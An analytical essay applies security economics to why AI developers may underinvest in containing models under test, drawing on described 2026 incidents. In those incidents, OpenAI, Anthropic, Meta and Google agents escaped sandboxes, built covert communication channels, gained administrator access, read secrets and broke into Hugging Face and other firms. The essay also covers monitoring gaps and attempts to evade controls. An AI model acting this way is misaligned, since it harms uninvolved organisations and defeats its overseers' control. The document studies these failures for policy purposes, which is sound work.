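# Why AI Developers May Underinvest in Securing Their Own Research Environments

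## Research environments, containment and the meaning of underinvestment

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their staff train a model, test it and use it on the company's own systems before releasing it, and sometimes without any plan to release it. The computers, networks and accounts they use for this make up the developer's research environment. In 2026, models being tested got out of research environments and into the computers of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Preventing this costs money and slows research, and each developer largely decides for itself how much to invest in prevention. Economists have long asked whether firms have reason to spend too little on computer security, and the same question now applies to AI developers and their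 unreleased models.

### What runs in a research environment

A model in a research environment often runs as an agent, which means it works on a task over many steps, writing and running code, opening files and using other software, without a person approving each step. Training itself depends on this, because in reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the model attempts tasks by trial and error and the process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The code usually runs in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the model's actions and restricts what they can affect.

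Developers also use their models for internal work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the most sensitive jobs: AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure that supports this work. A model that maintains infrastructure needs access to it, so a developer cannot simply isolate every model.

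Some of these models are versions that no customer will ever use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes several kinds. "Helpful-only" models lack the built-in safeguards of the released version. "Model organisms" are trained to misbehave, for instance by cheating for rewards, so that researchers can study the behaviour. Others are trained further on hazardous material to find out how much a malicious user could get from the model after release. The commentary adds that some internal versions may never be evaluated for how dangerous they are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies also hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal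 doesn't make it safe."

A released model comes with product safeguards, chiefly monitoring for misuse and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Testers sometimes switch these off on purpose, because being blocked repeatedly makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI (2026) says it ran its July cybersecurity tests without classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disabled the classifiers in an evaluation that began on 25 July and also gave the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Anthropic also ran the test models involved in its own 2026 incidents without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models kept their safety training.

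Developers have a sound reason to test models with reduced safeguards, because a developer that underestimates a model will release it with safeguards that are too weak. But this also means that a model is at its most dangerous when the research environment is nearly all that keeps it from reaching other people's computers. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of the 2026 incidents, without pointing to a particular case. Product safeguards and containment are partial substitutes, so a developer that reduces safeguards for a test needs stronger containment.

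### What containment buys and what it costs

Containment means the measures that keep a model in a research environment from reaching systems the developer has not given it access to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion, describes in fair detail what spending on containment buys.

Part of the spending goes to stronger sandboxes for code that a model has written or that the company distrusts for other reasons. Part goes to the network, where OpenAI now cuts riskier work off from the internet and arranges the barriers so that one compromised component does not open a way out. The company also pays to test those barriers continuously with simulated attacks. It pays separately for monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token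 (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

Responding to an alert requires staff on call and the authority to stop the activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After the July intrusion, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules are easy to write but much harder to apply, because stopping a run delays everyone waiting for its results.

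OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published the August statement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

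In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that make models more capable, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

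Any measure of investment in containment therefore has to include money, staff, computing power and research delay. Delay is probably the largest of these for a company whose income depends on keeping up with its rivals, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to measure. Even if a developer published its security budget, that figure would understate its investment in containment.

### Theft and escape

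Two dangers compete for a developer's security spending. Outsiders may steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, or a model may escape, which means that during training or testing it reaches systems it was supposed to stay away from. This definition applies whether or not the model intended to escape. Anthropic said that its model Claude did not deliberately try to leave the test environment in any of the company's incidents, but Claude models did break into the systems of three companies.

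Model weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use once stolen. A 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. A firm whose intellectual property is stolen loses exclusive use of it. It can expect lower revenue, and investors will charge it more for capital, according to *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a study by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. This loss is large and certain enough to give a developer a strong commercial reason to guard its weights, regardless of any harm to others. Others might well suffer too, since a thief can run the model without restrictions.

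When a model escapes during a test, more of the harm falls on outsiders. The organisation whose systems it enters has to detect the intrusion, investigate it and rebuild, even though it had no say in how the test was run. The developer loses some reputation and research time but keeps its weights, its customers' data and its lead.

Preventing theft and preventing escape also require different spending. To prevent theft, a developer encrypts the weights, limits how many people can access them, guards the data centre and restricts how fast data can leave. To prevent escape, it sandboxes the code that models run, monitors the models and stays ready to stop them. Some spending helps with both, especially spending on network isolation and skilled security staff. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, that would be both a theft and an escape, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*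 treats this possibility as a form of insider threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise distinguishes threats posed by internal models and insiders from the threat of outside hackers.

But a measure can work well against one danger and do nothing about the other. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive internal systems, which protected Anthropic but not the three companies. Similarly, the security that Amodei wanted to improve during the November delay was, in his words, that "guarding its model weights", which protects against theft. The alignment work he announced alongside it may also make escapes less likely.

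The best-known scale of AI security deals only with theft. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could likely stop:

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
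| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 4 requires far larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier developers at roughly level 3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to research know-how, again focusing on the risk that outsiders will obtain something valuable.

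RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a developer's level on the study's scale is weak evidence of how well it contains its models. Many of the measures serve both purposes, and level 3 already assumes an attacker who starts with some inside access. But a model under test starts inside the developer's systems by design, with tools and computing power the developer gives it, and a company could reach level 4 without spending much on monitoring its agents.

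### What underinvestment means

Underinvestment in containment means spending less than the amount that would minimise the total cost to everyone, including both the containment itself and the harm from escapes that still happen. A developer that considers only its own costs will aim for the amount that is cheapest for the firm. Incentives can explain the gap between these two amounts, which the Council of Economic Advisers called "rational underinvestment". The phrase is apt because the gap can arise without anyone in the firm being careless. A developer may also misjudge the risk and spend less than its own interest requires, but better information would correct that error.

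To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose an escape would cost the developer $100 million and others $400 million, and the developer can choose among four levels of yearly containment spending. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the two right-hand columns show containment spending plus the average yearly loss from escapes.

| Containment spending | Chance of an escape in a year | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to everyone |
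|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40 | 160 |
| 20 | 15% | 35 | 95 |
| 40 | 8% | 48 | 80 |
| 80 | 5% | 85 | 105 |

The developer does best by spending 20, but spending 40 would be best for everyone combined, so it underinvests by 20. If it also had to pay for the strangers' losses, its cheapest choice would be to spend 40.

At the best level of spending, $40 million a year, an escape still happens about once every twelve years. Doubling that spending would cost another $40 million a year and prevent only $15 million of expected harm. A breach alone therefore does not prove underinvestment. A clean record is also weak evidence of adequate spending, because a developer that spends $20 million a year, half of what it should, has no escapes in 85% of years.

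A burst of spending after a breach is equally ambiguous evidence of underinvestment. OpenAI attributed its new controls in August to both the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. More capable models are more likely to escape and could do more harm if they did, so more containment is justified for both the developer's sake and everyone else's. Spending that was adequate in the spring could therefore have been too low by August. Better evidence of underinvestment would show that a developer passed over a measure that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, given what the company knew at the time, and that most of the harm would have fallen on other people.

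Three explanations could account for lasting underinvestment. First, an escape could harm people who had no part in the developer's decision and receive no compensation, which economists call an externality. Second, if customers and investors cannot tell which developers have good containment, careful developers earn nothing extra for their care. Third, the law may not make developers pay for the damage they cause, perhaps because victims cannot prove fault or because the damage exceeds what the company could pay. The opposing view is that lost research time, damaged reputation and the fear of regulation already give developers enough reason to spend on containment. The choice of remedy depends partly on which explanation is correct. Publishing audit results could help customers and investors identify careful developers, but it would do much less about harm to people who never buy anything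 from the developer.

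## The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer deciding how much containment is worth, because OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff saw and did in the weeks before the break-in. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since acknowledged escapes by their own models.

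### Warnings before the intrusion

Over a period of weeks, the models got out by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI's test systems relied on. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the earliest irregular activity to 20 April. Staff first noticed signs of it in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. Telling the security incident responders would have taken very little effort, but in early July their leaders still did not know that the agents had found a way to communicate.

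On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws, and saw agents moving through the network in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Stopping would have delayed the test, while continuing seemed to do OpenAI no harm because all the activity responders had traced was internal. OpenAI would also bear only part of any later harm to outsiders. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks after that advice.

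Late on 4 July, the agents crashed a shared internal service by overloading it. This time OpenAI responded quickly. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again. The pause gave responders time to fix the faults they had found, but it was too short for anyone to work out what the agents had been doing with those faults.

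The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

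Every alert in this sequence concerned OpenAI's own systems. The 19 July alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI alone after 13 July, the company might well have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

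OpenAI's response grew with the harm to OpenAI. An alert changed nothing, an outage that interrupted research led to a short stop, and a public breach of another company led to weeks of restrictions. A firm concerned mainly with its own losses would behave this way, but the responders also knew more at each step, so a firm that cared equally about outsiders might have acted similarly, at least after June. OpenAI's own verdict is slightly inconsistent. Its 26 August summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying technical report says "could".

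### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not apply

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

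That estimate is for the monitors OpenAI had in late August, after it had expanded them and studied the incident closely. The earlier monitors might have been slower. Paging the security team also does not stop a test, as the advice of 27 June shows. The estimate is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could have known in time, but weaker evidence that it would have acted.

OpenAI left the tests unmonitored because it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered riskiest because they combined capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A test with no direct internet access looked safer by that standard. That ranking was defensible as long as the isolation held, but from late May an internal team had seen that it sometimes failed.

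The lack of monitors on the tests is the best evidence of underinvestment in the OpenAI case. The company was already using them elsewhere. Extending them to the tests would have required computing power and staff to answer the alerts, but it would not have spoiled the results, because a monitor that only watches does not restrict what a model can do.

The absence of product safeguards is harder to judge, because OpenAI left them off on purpose to avoid underestimating the models' abilities. But some safeguards might not have interfered much with the test. When OpenAI later reran it with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" tool, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous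 ones. Models restricted in this way might not show their full ability, a possibility OpenAI had reason to investigate before the intrusion as well as after it.

ExploitGym's design added to the danger. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. Dropping unsolved tasks would save money, but they are the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. OpenAI has since put more effort into training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The intrusion did not help the models cheat, since their scores did not improve.

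OpenAI also allowed the test systems a limited connection to a service for installing software. It said its network controls balanced security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has audited nuclear systems, told Booth that the connection meant the environment was not truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, doubted that even best practice would always be enough against future models. If he is right, the case for monitoring is stronger, because developers will need to detect quickly when their barriers fail.

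The July intrusion was new in scale, but OpenAI already knew that its models could escape. The employee who spoke to Booth said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. One anonymous employee is thin evidence, but the day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model escaped its sandbox.

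### What OpenAI changed, and at what price

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, it had shut down the work it had identified as using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Across its research clusters, it also suspended work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

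OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time.

OpenAI put these changes in place within weeks, which shows that they were feasible, but the company said from the start that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The training pause and suspended work described above accounted for the largest part of that slowdown. Separately, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the release of a model that had played no part in the intrusion.

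Some of this delay would have happened without the escape. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Astra had also reached a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing development. Even so, the pause was the first time the company had halted any development over safety concerns. In late September it paused training on its most capable models again, after further episodes came to light.

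### Who bore the costs

Hugging Face had to repair the damage from a test it knew nothing about. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and to several credentials its services use. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, while staff worked around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which made a little work for each of a large number of people.

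The investigation took a lot of work, partly because the agents had taken so many actions. Hugging Face eventually counted about 17,600. Most had failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but investigators had to go through all of them to find the ones that mattered. Hugging Face said that doing this by hand was impractical, so it built an AI system to do it (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). It first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open model on its own computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had run its test without safeguards of this kind.

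Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request was for future defences, so the figure is a poor measure of the damage. OpenAI gave the company access to its models for cyber defence and worked with its investigators.

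Other outsiders had smaller losses. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents also used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data. They took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal said its own platform remained secure. The maker of the flawed software had to fix it, with help from OpenAI.

Some of the people affected had no connection to the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found close to 30 edits by OpenAI's agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The researchers also linked the agents to tens of thousands of requests to a single news page at Vanderbilt University. Those requests left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. Harms like these are small and scattered, and a teacher whose wiki has been vandalised is unlikely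 to seek compensation from OpenAI.

OpenAI suffered direct harm too. Its agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company had to rebuild the affected cluster, though customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI therefore had selfish reasons to watch the tests more closely, so its failure to do so was probably due in part to misjudgement, and not only to the fact that others would bear the harm.

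Neither company's account of the incident gives a dollar figure for its losses, so they cannot be compared directly. OpenAI's delay may well have cost more than Hugging Face's clean-up. But OpenAI chose how long to pause and got a more secure research environment as a result, whereas Hugging Face did not benefit from what OpenAI learned about its models' abilities from the test.

### Escapes at Anthropic, Meta and Google

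OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs involved the same company, where Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model published software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

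These escapes took no ingenuity, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, had left the models with internet access that neither firm knew about. Anthropic wrote that either company could have checked the connections before testing, monitored the logs in real time or reviewed them more thoroughly.

Anthropic's failure to check its records sooner is the clearest case of a developer neglecting a measure that required little effort. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next, so it took two days to find evidence that had been in its records for up to three months. By then Anthropic knew what to look for, and reviewing 141,006 runs also takes computing power. But even if a routine check had taken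 days, the effort would have been small compared with the harm of breaking into three organisations.

The victims did not provide an early warning either. Anthropic informed all three on 27 July, and the two it initially reached had not noticed anything. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear about only some of the damage its models do.

Anthropic was putting effort into security in general. Gizmodo reported that from early April it moved many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to work on "security, reliability, and privacy", and prioritized this work over research where necessary. But the first escapes happened that same month, from a test environment that a contractor provided.

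After the incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that the company also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The training pause followed these incidents and a separate one, also described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test.

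Meta also said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, which the model used to hack another company, CTV News reported. Two frontier developers therefore had models escape through the same contractor. Hiring an outside tester can give a developer an independent assessment and a wider range of tests, but the developer and the tester may each assume that the other has checked the connections.

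Google had three similar cases. In each, its model stopped after determining that it had entered a real company's systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Google had known about the cases since July and disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the intrusions had caused no harm and did not warrant public disclosure.

| Developer | Outsiders whose systems its models entered | How the cases became public |
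|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI announced its role five days later |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic announced them after searching its records |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed the case around the time of a press report |
| Google | Real companies, in three cases | Google confirmed them after a newspaper asked |

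Of the four, only Anthropic announced its escapes without a victim disclosing them or the press approaching it first, and it started looking because of OpenAI's announcement. The known cases are therefore a minimum. A Reuters report carried by the Israeli technology news site CTech said that OpenAI investigators had gone back through old logs and found further breakouts, though Reuters could not establish how many.

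### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

This count covers attempts to get around safeguards or monitoring as well as attempts to leave a sandbox, and it includes failed attempts. Some incidents occurred in tests in which the company was deliberately provoking the model to misbehave. Most incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.

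Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large number of incidents. For example, a hypothetical developer that ran 500,000 tests and flagged 4% of them would have 20,000 incidents to investigate. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because Anthropic had designed the tasks so that escaping was the only way to solve them.

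The count does show that attempts to get around controls are common enough for developers to plan for them. In July, OpenAI could plausibly say that its controls had reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but a developer with thousands of such attempts in its records can no longer say that about the next escape. The count also shows how large the backlog of checks had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

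People disagree about how much the developers could have prevented, and how easily. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would avoid some of what made the Hugging Face case look so dangerous, and some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because capable models find routes that no human has thought of. The Anthropic cases support the view that simple fixes would help, since checking a connection or reading the logs would probably have been enough. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws, so the initial escape would have been harder to prevent, but staff had two weeks after the June alert to stop the tests before the break-in at Hugging Face.

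## The view that developers spend too little because others bear the harm

A developer pays the whole cost of containment but bears only part of the harm when containment fails. This is the simplest explanation for underinvestment, and security researchers developed it for banks and home computers more than twenty years ago.

### Who can prevent a failure and who pays for it

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually had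 epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud.

Anderson argued that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In his example, however, the American banks spent less on security than the European ones but spent it more effectively. A developer could likewise have a large security budget and still neglect the harm to outsiders.

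His second example is closer to an escape. In early 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson credited the economist Hal Varian with observing that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. A frontier developer similarly has a strong motive to prevent theft of its weights but a much weaker one to prevent escapes, because others would bear much of the harm.

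However, the comparison with home computers understates the developer's responsibility. Each hijacked computer added very little to the flood of traffic, so its owner could fairly say that securing it would have made no difference. By contrast, OpenAI's containment alone determined whether its models reached Hugging Face.

In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared the escapes to industrial accidents. He wrote that governments regulate chemical plants because the fumes drift over people "who never signed a contract with the plant". He contrasted the escapes with two more familiar kinds of computer failure. When part of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud goes down, much of the internet fails too, but the customers chose the service and their contracts provide for downtime. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike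 disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded airlines, but everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face, however, had not agreed to any risk from OpenAI's tests.

A contract gives a customer some power before anything goes wrong. The customer can ask for guarantees, demand a lower price or go elsewhere, so a careless supplier loses money. A stranger who does not know that a test is happening can only complain or sue afterwards.

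Mogull slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the victim had no relationship at all with the company responsible. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that gave Hugging Face no say over OpenAI's internal tests. Mogull also thought these were the first significant cyber accidents to hit strangers directly. The floods of 2000 hit strangers too, but they involved criminals exploiting the owners' carelessness, whereas the harm in July 2026 came directly from a company's own test.

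### What a firm should spend to protect itself

Anderson's argument implies underspending on security but doesn't show how much firms should spend. To estimate that, economists usually start with the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which Krutilla et al. (2021) call foundational. The model addresses how much a firm should spend on security if it counts only its own losses.

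In their model, v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, L is the firm's loss from a breach, z is the extra spending, and a measures how well that spending works. In the simplest version, spending z reduces the chance of a breach to v/(az + 1). The first dollars help most, and no amount of money removes the risk completely. The firm's expected cost is the remaining expected loss plus the spending:

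vL/(az + 1) + z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when avL/(az + 1)² = 1, which gives

az + 1 = √(avL)

If avL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would not pay for itself. Gordon and Loeb also multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attempts a breach. Setting that chance to 1 is reasonable for a frontier developer, given how many attempts to get around controls the companies were investigating by September.

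Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing extra. In the simple version above, the maximum is 25% of vL, and the firm reaches it only when avL equals 4.

The ceiling depends on several conditions. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach. They assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average cost, and already has basic security in place, so further spending has no fixed cost. They also excluded catastrophic losses. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the ceiling to a much wider range of formulas, while Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

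### Adding the losses of outsiders

The original model counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added the losses that a breach causes to other organisations and individuals. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe this change as making L the sum of the firm's loss and everyone else's. The rest of the reasoning is the same, so the best spending for society is at most 37% of the total expected loss. A firm that ignores losses to others uses the smaller L and spends less than is best for society.

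An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of an escape in a given period without extra containment (v = 0.5), a is 0.1, and an escape would cost the developer $100 million (L = 100, with amounts in millions of dollars). Then avL is 5, its square root is about 2.24, and the developer does best by spending about $12.4 million.

Now suppose that the escape would also cost outsiders 300, for a total loss of 400. Spending about 34.7 on containment would minimize the expected cost to society, including the containment itself. If the developer spends only 12.4, the chance of an escape is about 22% and the expected cost to society is about 102. At 34.7, the chance falls to about 11% and the expected cost to about 79.

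The result depends heavily on how much of the loss falls on outsiders. In the table, the developer always loses 100 from an escape and spends 12.4, and only the outsiders' loss varies.

| Outsiders' loss | Best spending for everyone | Total cost if the developer spends 12.4 | Total cost at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| 300 | 34.7 | 101.8 | 79.4 |
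| 900 | 60.7 | 236.0 | 131.4 |

When outsiders lose a quarter as much as the developer, underinvestment matters little because correcting it would save only 0.3. When they lose nine times as much, underinvestment adds about 80% to society's costs. Anyone arguing that developers underinvest therefore has to show that outsiders bear a large share of the harm, not just some of it.

In the example, the first million dollars spent on containment saves the developer about $4.5 million in expected losses, so it would spend that much even if it ignored harm to others. Once it has spent $12.4 million, another million saves the developer only $1 million but saves everyone combined $4 million. Ignoring harm to outsiders should therefore lead a firm to reject expensive precautions but still take cheap ones.

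By that test, the externality explains some of the failures of 2026 better than others. It fits OpenAI's decision in June to let ExploitGym continue, because stopping a test for weeks is expensive. Misjudgement better explains Anthropic's failure to read its own logs, since two days of checking would probably have been worthwhile for Anthropic's sake alone.

### Where containment differs from ordinary security

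Some containment is useless until a developer has spent a lot on it. For example, a half-finished move to isolated machines leaves the tests where they were. Suppose that in the example above, no containment worked until the developer had spent 20 on new infrastructure. The developer's own cost would be at least 54.7 with containment and 50 without it, so it would do nothing. Society's cost would then be 200, when containment could have reduced it to 99.4. A fixed cost can thus lead a developer that would have spent moderately too little on extra containment to spend nothing on it.

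Gordon and Loeb also treated attempted breaches as something that happens to a firm, but a developer creates the attempts itself when it runs a capable model on a hacking test. It can reduce them by running fewer tests, using a weaker model or leaving safeguards on. A developer that ignores outsiders may therefore run too many dangerous tests and contain each one too loosely. But tests can also help outsiders by revealing a dangerous model before its release, so considering outsiders favours safer testing but not clearly less of it.

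A third difference concerns models that are very hard to contain. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, the chance of a breach is v with no spending and v raised to the power az + 1 after spending z. When v is close to 1, spending barely reduces the chance of a breach, and the firm may do best to spend nothing. With a loss of $400,000 and a at 0.00001, they found that a firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. If the loss were four times as large, spending would be justified for v from about 1.5% up to about 93%. A developer counting only its own losses might therefore spend nothing on containing a very capable model when everyone's losses together would justify spending. The developer could also decide not to run the model, an option Gordon and Loeb's firm does not have.

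Their exclusion of catastrophic losses probably matters most for future models. They noted that a decision-maker who dislikes risk would spend more than their formula suggests, and most people dislike the risk of a catastrophe. The figures above are therefore likely to be too low for the worst escapes.

### When one developer's escape costs the others

Other developers can also be harmed. Mogull warned that if the incidents continue and companies cannot show that they are in control, governments become more likely to regulate, with "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver". A law passed after an escape at one company would apply to its competitors too. Each developer therefore pays the full cost of its own containment, while the whole industry benefits from the lower risk of regulation.

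In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analysed how much effort people make when a system's reliability depends on several of them and each considers only their own benefits and costs. He compared three cases to a city's defences: one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work (total effort), one wall that is only as good as its lowest point (weakest link), and several walls of which only the highest matters (best shot).

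| Case | What reliability depends on | What happens when each party acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's effort added together | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | The party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all |
| Best shot | The highest effort | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride |

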